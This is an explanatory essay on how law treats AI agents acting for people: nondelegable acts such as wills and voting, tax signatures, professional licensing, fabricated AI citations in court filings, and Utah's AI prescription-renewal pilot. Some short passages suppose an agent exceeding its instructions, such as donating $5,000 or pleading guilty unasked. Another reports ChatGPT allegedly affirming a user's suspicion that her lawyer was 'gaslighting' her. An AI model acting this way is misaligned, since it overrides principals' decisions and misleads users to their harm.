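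Pattison and colleagues want to limit that remedy too. They accept that websites may restrict agents to prevent fraud, protect other people's privacy or avoid excessive costs, and that some places, such as support groups, may be for humans only. But a restriction would have to suit its aim, be the least restrictive way of achieving it, and do more good than harm. Protecting a company from competition would not count as a legitimate aim.

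Amazon's rule that agents must identify themselves would easily pass this test, but its ban on agents in customers' accounts might not, because Amazon could instead ask customers to confirm large or unusual orders. The researchers also doubt that lost advertising revenue justifies a ban, since people may lawfully use ad blockers. However, a website may also refuse to serve people who use ad blockers, which weakens the comparison.

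The researchers would require agents to identify themselves, and websites to disclose which agents they block and why. The requirements depend on each other. Perplexity has little reason to identify its agent if Amazon can block every agent that does so. But if agents may disguise themselves, Amazon cannot apply a narrower rule, because it cannot tell which visitors the rule covers.

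## Acts a person must do in person

So far Dr Ruiz's AI agent has mostly bought things, which people have always been able to send others to do. But some acts have no legal effect unless she does them herself. Under section 3.04(3) of the American Law Institute's Restatement, if an act is not delegable, an agent's performance of it does not count as the principal's. For example, if her brother makes a will for her while she is at work, the will is invalid, however well he knows her wishes.

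The section doesn't list these acts, so they have to be identified from other sources, such as election law and the law of wills. It also mentions only agents, whereas the tool view treats what software does as the user's own act. Taken literally, this would let a program make a woman's will even though her brother can't make it for her. That is clearly wrong, but the flaw in the argument isn't obvious.

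### Personal acts and nondelegable duties

Making a will is a personal act, which has legal effect only if the right-holder does it. A personal act differs from a nondelegable duty, which other people may carry out although the person who owes it remains liable.

Filing a tax return on time is a nondelegable duty. The Supreme Court held in 1985 that relying on an agent does not by itself excuse a late return. Wayne Lee, a Florida surgeon, hired an accountant to prepare and file his returns for 2014, 2015 and 2016, but the accountant never filed them, according to The Tax Adviser's *Boyle rule applies to e-filed returns*. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) charged Lee more than $70,000 in penalties, and a federal appeals court upheld them (Justia's *Wayne Lee v. USA* (2023)). Procedurally Taxing's *Boyle Strikes Again* describes a harsher case, in which a prisoner had to pay penalties although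 the lawyer he trusted with his returns had embezzled his money and filed nothing.

To tell the two apart, suppose the helper does everything perfectly. If Lee's accountant had filed on time, Lee would have met his duty. But if Dr Ruiz's brother writes exactly the will she wanted and signs it without her, the will is still invalid.

### Why it has to be her

A power of attorney is a document that authorizes an agent to act for another person, the principal. Under Florida's statute, *Powers of Attorney and Similar Instruments* (Florida Senate, 2024), it cannot authorize the agent to vote in a public election, make or revoke a will, or swear to what the principal personally knows.

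**Voting.** An election is meant to add up the judgments of individual citizens. If people could hand their votes to others, one person could collect many votes. In England and Wales, the *Mental Capacity Act 2005* allows others to make many decisions for a person who has lost mental capacity, but not to decide how that person votes. British voters may, however, appoint another voter as a proxy. The law limits how many people one proxy can act for, which reduces the risk of someone collecting votes.

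**Making a will.** A will takes effect when its maker can no longer explain what she meant or complain of a forgery, so the law usually requires her signature and witnesses. Someone else may sign her name if she directs it and is present, which generally means within sight or hearing. UETA's electronic contracting rules do not cover wills.

**Marrying.** The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* does not allow anyone to consent to marriage or sex on another person's behalf. Consent is most of what matters in a marriage, so marrying someone without it would injure them even if the match were excellent. Montana and a few other American states allow some weddings by proxy, mainly for members of the armed forces. The stand-in speaks the words at the ceremony but doesn't choose the spouse.

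**Swearing and testifying.** Sworn evidence is useful because the witness knows something and risks punishment for lying. If Dr Ruiz sees a car crash, her AI agent can draft her statement, but the agent did not see the crash and cannot be punished for lying. In court, the other side can also question her and the jury can watch her answer. A log from her software might be evidence, but as a record that somebody has to vouch for, not as her testimony.

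**Pleading guilty.** A defendant who pleads guilty gives up her trial, so in federal felony cases the judge must speak to her personally to check that she understands this and that nobody has forced her. Her lawyer can negotiate and advise, but the decision is hers. The Supreme Court applied similar reasoning in *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018). McCoy, charged with three murders, insisted that he was innocent. His lawyer thought the evidence was overwhelming and told the jury that McCoy was the killer, hoping to save him from a death sentence. The Court ordered a new trial without asking whether the strategy had hurt McCoy's chances.

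Many courts accept guilty pleas to traffic offences online, and an AI agent could easily fill in the form. If Dr Ruiz has told an agent to clear her inbox and it finds a speeding ticket, it should ask her before pleading guilty. She may have a defence, or she may not have been driving.

### Votes and gifts that others can make

A shareholder can appoint a proxy to vote for her. The Restatement allows the proxy to be irrevocable, for instance to protect a lender, where company law permits it. A share is property, and its owner may sell the vote along with it, whereas votes in public elections may not be sold.

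Company statutes are generally written on the assumption that a shareholder's proxy is a person. This hardly matters in practice, because the form companies send shareholders usually names human proxies and has space for voting instructions. An AI agent can fill in the form, and the named people then cast the votes.

A person can also delegate the power to make gifts, but only expressly. Under the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws' *Uniform Power of Attorney Act* (2006), an agent with general authority to do everything the principal could do still may not give away her property or change who receives her life insurance. The Act requires an express grant for these powers because of the risk to her property and estate plans. Florida requires her to sign or initial next to each such power, and gives no effect to a general grant of authority to do whatever she could do.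 A human agent whose Florida power of attorney contained only Dr Ruiz's instruction to keep the clinic running and look after her money would probably have very little authority, and certainly none to make gifts.

These statutes do not directly govern software, but they suggest a sensible default. Suppose the agent sends $5,000 to a charity because it has worked out that Dr Ruiz would benefit from the tax deduction. Under the tool view, the payment is hers. But a gift generally requires an intention to give, and she could reasonably argue that she had none.

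An AI program cannot serve as the agent in a power of attorney under the Uniform Power of Attorney Act, which defines an agent as a "person". That term includes companies and other organizations but not programs, so the program's provider might qualify. Florida is stricter and accepts only adult human beings and certain financial institutions with trust powers. Under Delaware's *Durable Personal Powers of Attorney Act*, as enacted, an agent has no authority until it signs a certificate confirming that it has read the document and promising to use reasonable caution and keep full records. A provider with millions of users may not want to promise this to each of them.

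It would be easier to appoint her brother and let him use the software. Florida restricts an agent's delegation to a "third person", but under the tool view a program isn't one. Her brother would still owe her an agent's duties, so he could not blame the software for a payment he should have checked.

### Signatures that certify

The hardest cases are those where a person signs to vouch for something, as when a lawyer signs a court filing or someone signs the federal form for buying a gun from a dealer.

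Dr Ruiz's AI agent can collect her receipts, work out her deductions and fill in every box of her tax return. When a preparer files the return electronically, Dr Ruiz signs an IRS form declaring, under penalties of perjury, that she has examined a copy of it and believes it to be "true, correct, and complete".

An agent can sign a person's US income tax return in some circumstances, so signing is not strictly a personal act. The circumstances the IRS lists are illness or injury, a continuous absence from the United States of 60 days, and permission from the IRS. The power of attorney must also specifically authorize the signature, as the IRS's *Section 6012 Regulations Question* (2011) explains.

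In *Herbert C. Elliott v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (1999), the United States Tax Court held that Elliott's 1990 tax return was invalid because his lawyer had signed it without a written power of attorney for that year. The lawyer had submitted the return in October 1991, writing that he was signing under a power of attorney. Four years later the IRS demanded another $6,237 in tax and a $647 penalty for late filing. Elliott argued that it was too late, because the IRS normally has three years from the date of filing. The court disagreed, because an invalid return had not started the three-year period. It upheld the signature rules partly because they stop taxpayers from avoiding civil and criminal liability for what a return contains.

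The IRS's rules for electronic signatures help to establish who signed a tax return, but not whether that person read it or even opened it. Dr Ruiz can sign with a typed name or a PIN. If she signs remotely, the preparer's software has to check her identity, typically with multiple-choice questions about things like a former address or her mortgage lender. After three failed attempts, she has to sign by hand.

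When a taxpayer clicks to sign a return without looking at it, she falsely declares that she has examined it, and nobody has checked the figures. The IRS can still hold her responsible for the return. If she has underpaid through carelessness, she can owe a penalty of 20% of the underpayment on top of the missing tax. A criminal conviction for a false return requires more than carelessness, although signing without looking would not help her before a jury.

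The position is worse if the AI agent does the clicking. It might well find her old address and mortgage lender in her e-mail. Elliott's lawyer at least wrote that he was signing for someone else, whereas this return would look as though Dr Ruiz had signed it. If she had read the return and told the agent to submit it, she could compare the agent to the wife in *Miller v. Commissioner* (1956), who signed her husband's return on his instructions while he and his accountant looked on. The court accepted that return, but under an older tax code. If she had only told the agent to do her taxes, she would never have made the declaration, and the IRS might say that she had not filed. Or, if that suited it better, the IRS might try to hold her to the return, since courts have sometimes stopped taxpayers from disowning a signature.

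A company director's vote raises the same problem, although no oath is involved. American company law generally does not let directors vote by proxy, because the shareholders chose those particular people for their judgment. Directors may rely on reports, and Delaware, where many large American companies are incorporated, protects directors who rely in good faith on officers, employees and suitable outside experts. These are all persons, so it is less certain that the protection covers a briefing straight from software.

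In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), a company's directors had approved its sale at a two-hour meeting without reading the merger agreement, relying largely on a 20-minute talk by the chief executive. Although the price was well above the market price of the shares, Delaware's Supreme Court found the directors grossly negligent because they had not informed themselves before deciding. A director who approves whatever her AI agent recommends does even less to inform herself than those directors did.

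Her vote would still count, as theirs did, and the main sanction is liability afterwards. That sanction is now fairly weak, because Delaware changed its law the following year to let companies shield directors from paying damages to the company or its shareholders for carelessness, including gross negligence.

### If software is only a pen

In *Whether the President May Sign a Bill...* (2005), the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the president could sign a bill by having a subordinate use an autopen, a machine that reproduces a signature. Under a common-law rule that goes back at least to the seventeenth century, a person can sign by directing someone else to write his name. But the office stressed that it was not suggesting the president could delegate the decision to approve the bill.

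The tool view works well here, since the autopen really is just a pen. The same reasoning should apply to a ballot. Suppose Dr Ruiz is abroad and her state has sent her an electronic ballot. She could give her AI agent either of these instructions:

1. "Mark Garcia for sheriff."
2. "Vote for whoever suits me best."

In the first case, the software decides nothing. It only marks the voter's choices, as a pen does, or the ballot-marking machines that many polling stations already provide. There is no objection in principle to this kind of help. Federal law also lets voters who are blind, disabled or unable to read choose someone to help them, with exceptions such as their employer.

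With the second instruction, the software chooses the candidate. Under the tool view, this would still be her act. That would be enough for a glove order, because contract law protects the order's result: the supplier gets paid, and Dr Ruiz gets her gloves or bears the loss. It doesn't matter much whether she thought about it. But election law protects her own judgment, and attributing the software's choice to her does not supply a judgment she never made. The argument about the will fails for the same reason. The tool view can determine who is bound by an act, but some acts also require a particular person to decide.

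Better software would not change this. An AI agent might choose better gloves than Dr Ruiz would, because some gloves are better than others whatever she thinks. It might also predict her vote correctly 99 times out of 100, but her vote is supposed to be whatever she decides, and she might change her mind with the ballot in front of her. If a million people let the same agent choose their votes, a change to its model could also change many votes at once.

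| What she tells her AI agent | What the software decides | Is it her act in law? |
|---|---|---|
| "Order gloves when we run low" | When, where and how many | Usually yes |
| "Vote my shares against the merger" | Nothing | Yes, if it submits a valid proxy form |
| "Mark Garcia for sheriff" | Nothing | Depends on the state's rules about help and equipment |
| "Vote for whoever suits me best" | The candidate | It should not count |
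| "I have read my tax return, so sign it" | Nothing | Uncertain; she should sign it herself |
| "Do my taxes and sign" | Whether the figures are right | No valid signature, though a court might not let her deny it |

A state may have good reasons to forbid even the first instruction about the ballot. If the agent's log records how Dr Ruiz voted, she can prove it to someone who has paid or threatened her, which the secret ballot is meant to prevent. A voting mistake is also harder to correct than an order for the wrong television, which she can return. Once officials have separated her ballot from her name, nobody can find it to correct it.

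A voter who must mark her own ballot can still ask an AI agent whom to vote for and copy down the answer. Voters have never had to show how much thought they gave their choice, and many follow a party leaflet. Copying the answer is only slightly different from letting the software vote, much as clicking on a tax return is only slightly different from letting the software click. But a voter who has to mark the ballot herself will at least see the name and can still refuse to choose it.

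## What a professional licence covers, and who may work under it

Dr Ruiz can authorize her brother to buy gloves for her, but not to treat her patients. Yet unlicensed people lawfully do much of the work in clinics and law firms, because a licensed person supervises them and is responsible for the result. Whether software can work under the same conditions depends on what the licence is for.

### What a licence does

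A professional licence lets someone who has passed a state board's tests do work that others may not. It also commits her to the profession's standard of care, and the board can suspend or revoke her licence if she falls below it.

Some American states once let people practise law without a licence. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, notes that an 1842 law in New Hampshire let every citizen over 21 do so. Illinois required a licence. In *Robb v. Smith* (1841), its Supreme Court rejected a legal brief because the plaintiff's agent, who had signed it, was unlicensed. The plaintiff had presumably consented to using this agent, but that was not enough, because the court thought the licensing statute protected clients against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders".

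Licensing also protects licence holders from competition. In North Carolina, non-dentists were whitening teeth for less than dentists charged, and the state's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, told them to stop. In 2015 the US Supreme Court held that the board was not immune from competition law. A profession that objects to software may likewise want to limit competition as well as protect the public.

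Dr Ruiz cannot lend her brother her licence because the way it protects patients depends on who holds it. The board has tested only her. If her brother hurts a patient, the board can suspend her, but that would not stop him from doing the same thing under another doctor's name.

An insurer suing OpenAI has pointed out that ChatGPT can pass a bar exam but "has not been admitted to practice law", as PYMNTS reports. The distinction matters because a bar exam covers a small sample of what lawyers do, and examiners assume that someone who answers well can probably manage the rest. That assumption is shakier for software, which may do very well in an exam and then fail at something any graduate could handle. The provider can also replace the model the day after the exam. Even a perfect score would not give a program duties to its clients or a career to lose.

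### Working under someone else's licence

The American Bar Association writes model rules of conduct for lawyers, which the states adopt with changes. Model Rule 5.5 forbids lawyers from helping anyone practise law without authorization. An official comment on the rule, quoted by the freelance-lawyer service LAWCLERK, still allows them to delegate work to assistants "so long as the lawyer supervises the delegated work" and remains responsible for it.

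Model Rule 5.3 sets out lawyers' duties to supervise nonlawyer assistants. Kansas's version, *RULE 5.3 Responsibilities Regarding Nonlawyer Assistance*, requires a firm's managers to make reasonable efforts to put suitable safeguards in place. A lawyer who directly supervises an assistant must make reasonable efforts to ensure that the assistant's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's own obligations. The lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if she ordered it, knowingly approved it, or learned of it in time to limit the damage and did nothing. North Carolina's *Guidelines on the use of paralegals* hold lawyers responsible for the work of freelance paralegals as well as employees.

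The ABA's guidelines (2018) let a lawyer delegate almost any task to a paralegal, but the lawyer must keep responsibility for taking on the client, setting the fee and giving a legal opinion. This responsibility is closer to a nondelegable duty than to a personal act. If a paralegal drafts a contract without errors and the lawyer approves it, the paralegal's role does not make the contract defective.

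### Where software could fit

A state can let software do licensed work in three ways:

- **Supervised tool.** A licensed person uses the software and answers for what it produces.
- **Suspended requirement.** The state suspends its licensing rules for a particular product, as Utah has for some AI prescribing.
- **Authorized company.** The state assesses the system and the company behind it, and holds the company responsible.

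| Approach | Whom or what the state assesses | Who checks the work | What the state can take away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised tool | The professional | The professional | Her licence |
| Suspended requirement | The product, often while people are already using it | Whoever the state's conditions name | The exemption |
| Authorized company | The company and its system | The company, under a regulator | The company's authorization |

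Lawyers mostly use AI as a supervised tool, and driving is the best-developed example of an authorized company.

### Who is driving?

Under the UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government can authorize a vehicle as self-driving if it can travel safely and lawfully with nobody watching the road. The safety principles must aim for authorized vehicles to be at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Each authorized vehicle needs a company to answer for how it drives. The company must be of good repute, have enough money and be able to keep the vehicle up to standard.

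The person in the driving seat becomes a "user-in-charge". Suppose Dr Ruiz takes such a car through London and reads her e-mail on the way:

- If the car drives itself through a red light, she has not committed the offence. The regulator can fine the company, or suspend or withdraw the authorization.
- If the car tells her to take over and she ignores it, she becomes responsible for the driving once the time allowed for the handover runs out.
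- If nobody has insured the car, she is responsible for that even while it drives itself.

Under an earlier statute, from 2018, if a self-driving car injures a pedestrian, the car's insurer generally pays compensation and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, such as the manufacturer. The pedestrian does not have to find out what went wrong in the software. In 2025 the government said it planned to have the 2024 Act fully in force in the second half of 2027.

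Under a law Texas passed in 2017, the owner of an automated driving system counts as the operator for the purposes of traffic law, whether or not the owner is in the car, so police can ticket the owner. The law also treats the system as licensed to drive, but the licence is nominal because no examiner had tested the system. In 2025 Texas moved closer to the British approach by requiring companies to get state authorization before running commercial vehicles without a human driver.

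Driving suits this approach unusually well because people usually notice crashes, and a regulator can count them per million miles. Feedback on legal work is much slower. A mistake in a will may go unnoticed for 30 years, and by then the person who could have explained what the will meant will have died.

### The lawyer's signature

Suppose the glove supplier sues Dr Ruiz for the $8,000, and her lawyer has an AI agent write the defence. When a party in a US federal court has a lawyer, Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign each of that party's filings. Many state courts have similar rules. The lawyer need not have written the filing, but by signing it she certifies that she has made a reasonable inquiry and that its legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it.

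The ABA's Formal Opinion 512, issued in July 2024, applies lawyers' existing duties to generative AI. How much checking a lawyer must do depends on the tool and the task, but she may not let the tool replace her professional judgment. In many cases she needs the client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from what users type. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time she spends instructing the software and checking its work, but not for the hours it saved her.

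The opinion also applies Rule 5.3 to AI, although that rule was written with people in mind. Treating AI like an assistant could matter when something goes wrong, because a lawyer with a dishonest paralegal can say that she supervised him reasonably and could not have known. If software is only her tool, an invented case in her brief is her own mistake, and the remaining question is whether she checked enough. Courts have mostly taken this second approach, and rightly, since a lawyer can look up a case before citing it.

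Judge P. Kevin Castel set the pattern for later cases in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), when he sanctioned two lawyers whose brief cited court decisions that ChatGPT had made up. "A fake opinion is not 'existing law,'" he wrote. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) says appeals courts now quote that line to lawyers.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves, but Hicks counts more than 800 that involve licensed lawyers. Many of the cases are from the United States, partly because its court records are easier to search. In the UK, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 confirmed and suspected cases by late October (Lee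 (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*).

The number of cases seems to be falling, though part of the fall may come from delays in recording them. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth, and he attributes the fall largely to better models and tools. Subtracting these from the database's total leaves 944 earlier cases, but Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in the last days of 2025. Charlotin has evidently added more than 200 older cases since then, and the figures for recent quarters may grow in the same way. With few exceptions, the database also leaves out inventions that no court noticed.

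Penalties vary widely. In May 2026 a judge fined one lawyer $1,000 and ordered him to take a three-hour course on AI. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes an Alabama case in which the lawyer had to pay more than $55,000 in the other side's fees, and the court recommended that the state bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise.

Lawyers who have lost the right to practise, even temporarily, over AI-generated work have often done something worse than fail to check it. In 2025 a federal court ordered Arleesha Wilson, a Cleveland lawyer, to produce four cases she had cited that nobody could find. She sent 1,395 pages of other cases, and did not admit that she could not find the four until the judge questioned her in person. The court fined her $7,500. On 24 November 2026 the Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely for this and for neglecting other clients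 (Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026)).

In June 2026 a federal appeals court suspended another lawyer, Mike Singh Sethi, for six months over invented material and false statements about his use of AI. The immigration authorities then suspended him too. The Board of Immigration Appeals' *Matter of Mike Singh SETHI, Attorney* (2026) rejected his argument that a duty to disclose or verify his use of AI would be enough to protect the public. A fine would have ended with one case, but the suspension carried over to other courts. Licensing adds this wider penalty to what an ordinary lawsuit can impose, and it works only because the same person would otherwise appear in later cases.

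### When the client has no lawyer

Nobody supervises the software when a person uses it instead of a lawyer. In January 2024 Graciela Dela Torre settled a disability claim with her employer's insurer. A year later her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen the case because she had signed a release. The insurer, Nippon Life, alleges that she uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT, asked whether her lawyer had been "gaslighting" her, and received the answer that he had. She dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to write 21 motions, a subpoena and eight other documents, according to the complaint quoted in ABA Journal's *OpenAI sued for practicing law without a license*. When that failed, she started a new lawsuit.

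Nippon sued OpenAI, accusing it of, among other things, practising law without a licence. Kalish reports that the case was still pending in October 2026. An earlier suit against another AI company, DoNotPay, failed in 2023 because the law firm that brought it could not show that it had been harmed. Nippon has a stronger claim of harm because it had to respond to those filings.

Americans may represent themselves in court and use books, forms and word processors to do it. If ChatGPT was just Dela Torre's tool, then only she was doing legal work, and she was allowed to. But Kalish thinks an unlicensed friend who gave her the same help would clearly have broken the law. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law, and that it cannot have the knowledge or intent that some of Nippon's other claims require. Nippon replies that it is suing OpenAI, not ChatGPT, and that a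 company is responsible for what its tools do.

Nippon's reply is sound, but it does not show that the company was practising law. In 1967 New York's highest court refused to treat a bestselling book on avoiding probate, complete with forms, as unlawful legal practice. The book gave every reader the same general advice, whereas ChatGPT allegedly read one woman's letters from her lawyer and told her that he was wrong, which is much more like what a lawyer does. But if every tailored answer about the law counted as legal practice, people who cannot afford a lawyer would lose much help.

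A court may be able to avoid deciding whether software can practise law, because Nippon's claims over the broken settlement and the abuse of the courts do not depend on the answer. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* argues that the case is about a defective product and that the unauthorized-practice claim "tests the wrong question".

In 2025 the Solicitors Regulation Authority for England and Wales authorized a firm, Garfield.Law, to provide legal services through AI. Garfield helps businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 through the small claims court, starting with a polite reminder letter. The software needs the client's approval before each step. It may not propose case law, which prevents the error that has caused American lawyers the most trouble, citing cases that AI made up. The firm must carry insurance, and named solicitors remain accountable for what the software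 produces.

Garfield therefore combines a supervised tool with an authorized company. An American start-up would struggle to copy this arrangement in Illinois, where a 1917 statute bans corporations from providing legal services to customers. Nippon did not rely on that statute, although Kalish considers it the obvious fit.

### Checking 1,000 documents a day

Suppose a firm like Garfield produces 1,000 letters a day, and one solicitor spends 30 seconds checking each. That takes eight hours and 20 minutes without a break. Thirty seconds may be enough to see whether the name and the amount match the file, but it is not enough to work out whether the client has a valid claim.

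Software can check whether a cited case exists with little human help. Hicks points out that only a careful reader will notice that a real case does not support the argument, and that only a lawyer who knows the client will notice a needless concession. Even the strongest models still make mistakes of this kind. As invented cases become rarer, a growing share of the errors left for the lawyer will be the ones that take longest to find.

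More time would not solve the problem, because people tend to trust the software's answer. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The researchers had deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. The radiologists were doing work that their licences covered, but when the suggestion was wrong rather than right, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among the least experienced and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

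Better software could also make its remaining errors harder to catch. In 2005 Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked people to look for tools in cluttered pictures, a task similar to screening luggage. People missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. Reading letters is a different task, so the figures may not carry over exactly. If they did, and 1% of the firm's letters were wrong, the solicitor would send out three of the ten bad letters she read each day. Over 250 working days, that is about 750 bad letters, compared with 2,500 if the firm sent them out without her review.

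Adding reviewers helps less if each relies on the others. In the case that ended with the $1,000 fine, a law clerk caught fabricated quotations in the first draft, but the lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the new version without reading it (Citizen Digital's *Courts cracking down on AI-assisted legal briefs*). In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken the rules over one brief, including the local counsel, who had received it at the last minute (Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). Judges can miss errors too. The May 2026 version of Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* includes a Georgia murder case in which invented authorities from a prosecutor's draft ended up in the trial court's order.

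The alternative is to check a sample thoroughly, which Formal Opinion 512 accepts for some work. A lawyer who uses AI to summarize a large set of contracts may not have to read every contract if she has tested the tool on a smaller set and found it accurate. Garfield's co-founder Philip Young planned to check everything at first and move to sampling later.

Checking 50 letters at five minutes each takes just over four hours. If ten of the day's 1,000 letters are wrong, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. Checking 300 would turn up at least one wrong letter about 97% of the time, but would take 25 hours. The solicitor could estimate the error rate by spreading the work over several days, as long as the provider did not change the model in the meantime. The estimate would not help the people who had already received wrong letters.

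A solicitor who works like this supervises a system rather than individual letters, and her exams did not test whether she can do that. Her role is closer to that of a self-driving car company, which the British regulator will require to monitor performance, report problems and fix them. For routine work at this volume, authorizing the company seems more honest than treating one person's signature as proof that she checked each document. The company could then be required to give every recipient a quick way to reach a solicitor who will read the file.

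## Prescribing medicine

Suppose a doctor's AI agent has the login for her clinic's prescribing system, and a patient asks for another 90 days of amlodipine, a common blood pressure drug. If the agent drafts the renewal and the doctor checks the patient's record before approving it, she is using the agent as a supervised tool. If the agent sends the renewal while she is asleep, no licensed person has decided that the patient should keep taking the drug.

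US states decide who may prescribe medicine. Federal law allows a pharmacy to dispense a prescription drug only on the prescription of "a practitioner licensed by law to administer such drug". Software is not a licensed practitioner, so these rules seem to exclude it from prescribing.

The rules are stricter for controlled drugs, such as opioids. Prescribers and pharmacies need a separate registration from the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which can revoke it. In early 2026 the DEA revoked the registration of a pharmacy that had filled hundreds of prescriptions outside the usual course of professional practice in Florida. To sign an electronic prescription for a controlled drug, Dr Ruiz has to prove her identity in two ways, for example with a password and a fingerprint. She may not let any other person use these credentials. Her staff may prepare the prescription, but she has to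 sign it.

A chatbot cannot do the physical examination that some prescriptions require. In a case about a physician assistant, published in the Federal Register in 2024, an expert witness said that before prescribing opioids, a Utah doctor must physically examine the patient, check a state database of controlled drugs, and try to get records from any earlier prescriber.

For drugs that are not controlled, Utah has let software do more.

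### What Utah promised

A 2024 statute lets Utah sign regulatory mitigation agreements, contracts that suspend named rules for one company's AI product for a limited time. In October 2025 the state signed one with Doctronic, whose chatbot has answered health questions since 2023. Utah's Division of Professional Licensing, which enforces the licensing rules, also signed it. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is the signed version, despite its title.

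Schedule A contains the state's main concessions:

- Doctronic's software may authorize the renewal of a Utah resident's existing prescription.
- The Division will not treat this as practising without a licence, as long as Doctronic keeps to the agreement.
- The Division will not discipline a clinician merely for being the "named prescriber" on these renewals, if she has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider.

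These promises do not make the software a licensed prescriber. The Office can end Doctronic's protection at any time and for any reason, whereas a doctor can normally contest the loss of her licence at a hearing. The agreement also does not prevent private lawsuits, and Doctronic must indemnify the two state agencies if someone sues them over its work.

| What could happen after a harmful renewal | Possible under the agreement? |
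|---|---|
| The Division acts against Doctronic for unlicensed practice | No, if Doctronic kept to the agreement |
| The Division disciplines a named prescriber who dealt with nobody | No |
| The Division disciplines a doctor who treated the patient carelessly | Yes |
| The Office ends the agreement | Yes |
| The patient sues Doctronic | Yes |
| A federal agency enforces federal law | Yes |

### The named prescriber

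Suppose a prescription renewal carries the name of Dr Novak, a Utah physician whom Doctronic pays. Pharmacists expect a prescription to come from someone like her, and the federal rule about licensed practitioners requires it. Normally her name would mean that she had judged the drug suitable and was risking her licence on that judgment. But once the software renews prescriptions without prior review, she may never have heard of the patient.

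If Dr Ruiz signed a pad of blank prescriptions for her receptionist to fill in, she could expect trouble with her licence. Dr Novak's role is similar, except that the state has reviewed the system that fills in the blanks and limited the drugs it can choose. That difference is an important reason to trust the system. It would be just as good a reason if the renewal named only Doctronic, so adding the name of a doctor who does nothing doesn't make the patient any safer.

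The condition about direct contact also gives Dr Novak a reason to let someone else answer the telephone. If a pharmacist calls because a dose looks too high and she takes the call, she has dealt directly with another health care provider and may lose her protection. The condition still has a sensible purpose, since a doctor who discusses a patient's treatment is practising medicine and should meet the usual standards.

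The exemption matters less while doctors review every renewal in advance. The ordinary rules probably apply to that review, because the doctor is doing more than letting her name be used.

### From request to pharmacy

Schedule B is Doctronic's own proposal, which the agreement makes binding. A renewal goes like this:

1. The patient proves her identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
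2. The software checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records, for a more recent prescription. If it finds one with a different dose, a clinician licensed in Utah takes over.
3. The software asks what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in the patient's health.
4. It applies clinical guidelines and either approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a doctor.
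5. An approved renewal goes to the pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it to one of Doctronic's doctors.

The software may not start a new drug or change a treatment plan, and the patient can ask for a human doctor at any point.

For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards. After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. (Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check only 10% of cases in the second phase. Schedule B requires all of them, though the Office's director can approve changes in writing.)

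These numbers are large enough to reveal common errors but not rare ones. If the software makes a dangerous mistake with one patient in 1,000, it has only a 22% chance of making it at least once among the first 250 patients. The chance rises to 71% over the first 1,250, after which the full review ends.

Schedule B also lists things to measure, such as how often doctors agree with the software, but sets no score that Doctronic must reach before moving to the next phase.

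### The drug list

Schedule C lists about 190 drugs that the software may renew. Most are common medicines, including statins, asthma inhalers, antidepressants and birth control pills. Some are riskier. Apixaban, for example, prevents strokes but can cause serious bleeding. Flecainide treats irregular heart rhythms but can provoke dangerous ones.

A few entries in Schedule C are odd, such as ketorolac, a strong painkiller. Its American label limits the tablets to five days, so renewing them for 30 days would make no sense. The drug also comes as eye drops, but the schedule does not specify the form.

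In May 2026, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) recommended removing flecainide from the list after doctors and pharmacists raised concerns. It also proposed that patients on apixaban answer questions about bleeding before each refill and see a doctor after about 90 days. The memorandum describes the list as excluding drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, yet it recommends laboratory tests for patients on two drugs on the list, apixaban and the blood pressure drug chlorthalidone.

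The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the state's Medical Licensing Board, reports that one drug is no longer on the list. The drug is presumably flecainide.

### The first five months

Utah published early results from its AI prescribing pilot in May 2026. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a doctor. A reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommendations and wanted more information, such as laboratory results, for the rest. A second doctor then reviewed those. In 97% of cases, at least one of the two thought renewal was appropriate.

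The table shows what these percentages would mean for 1,000 requests.

| What the software did | What the doctors thought | Requests |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | The first doctor agreed | 655 |
| Recommended renewal | The first wanted more information, but the second agreed with the software | 43 |
| Recommended renewal | Neither agreed | 22 |
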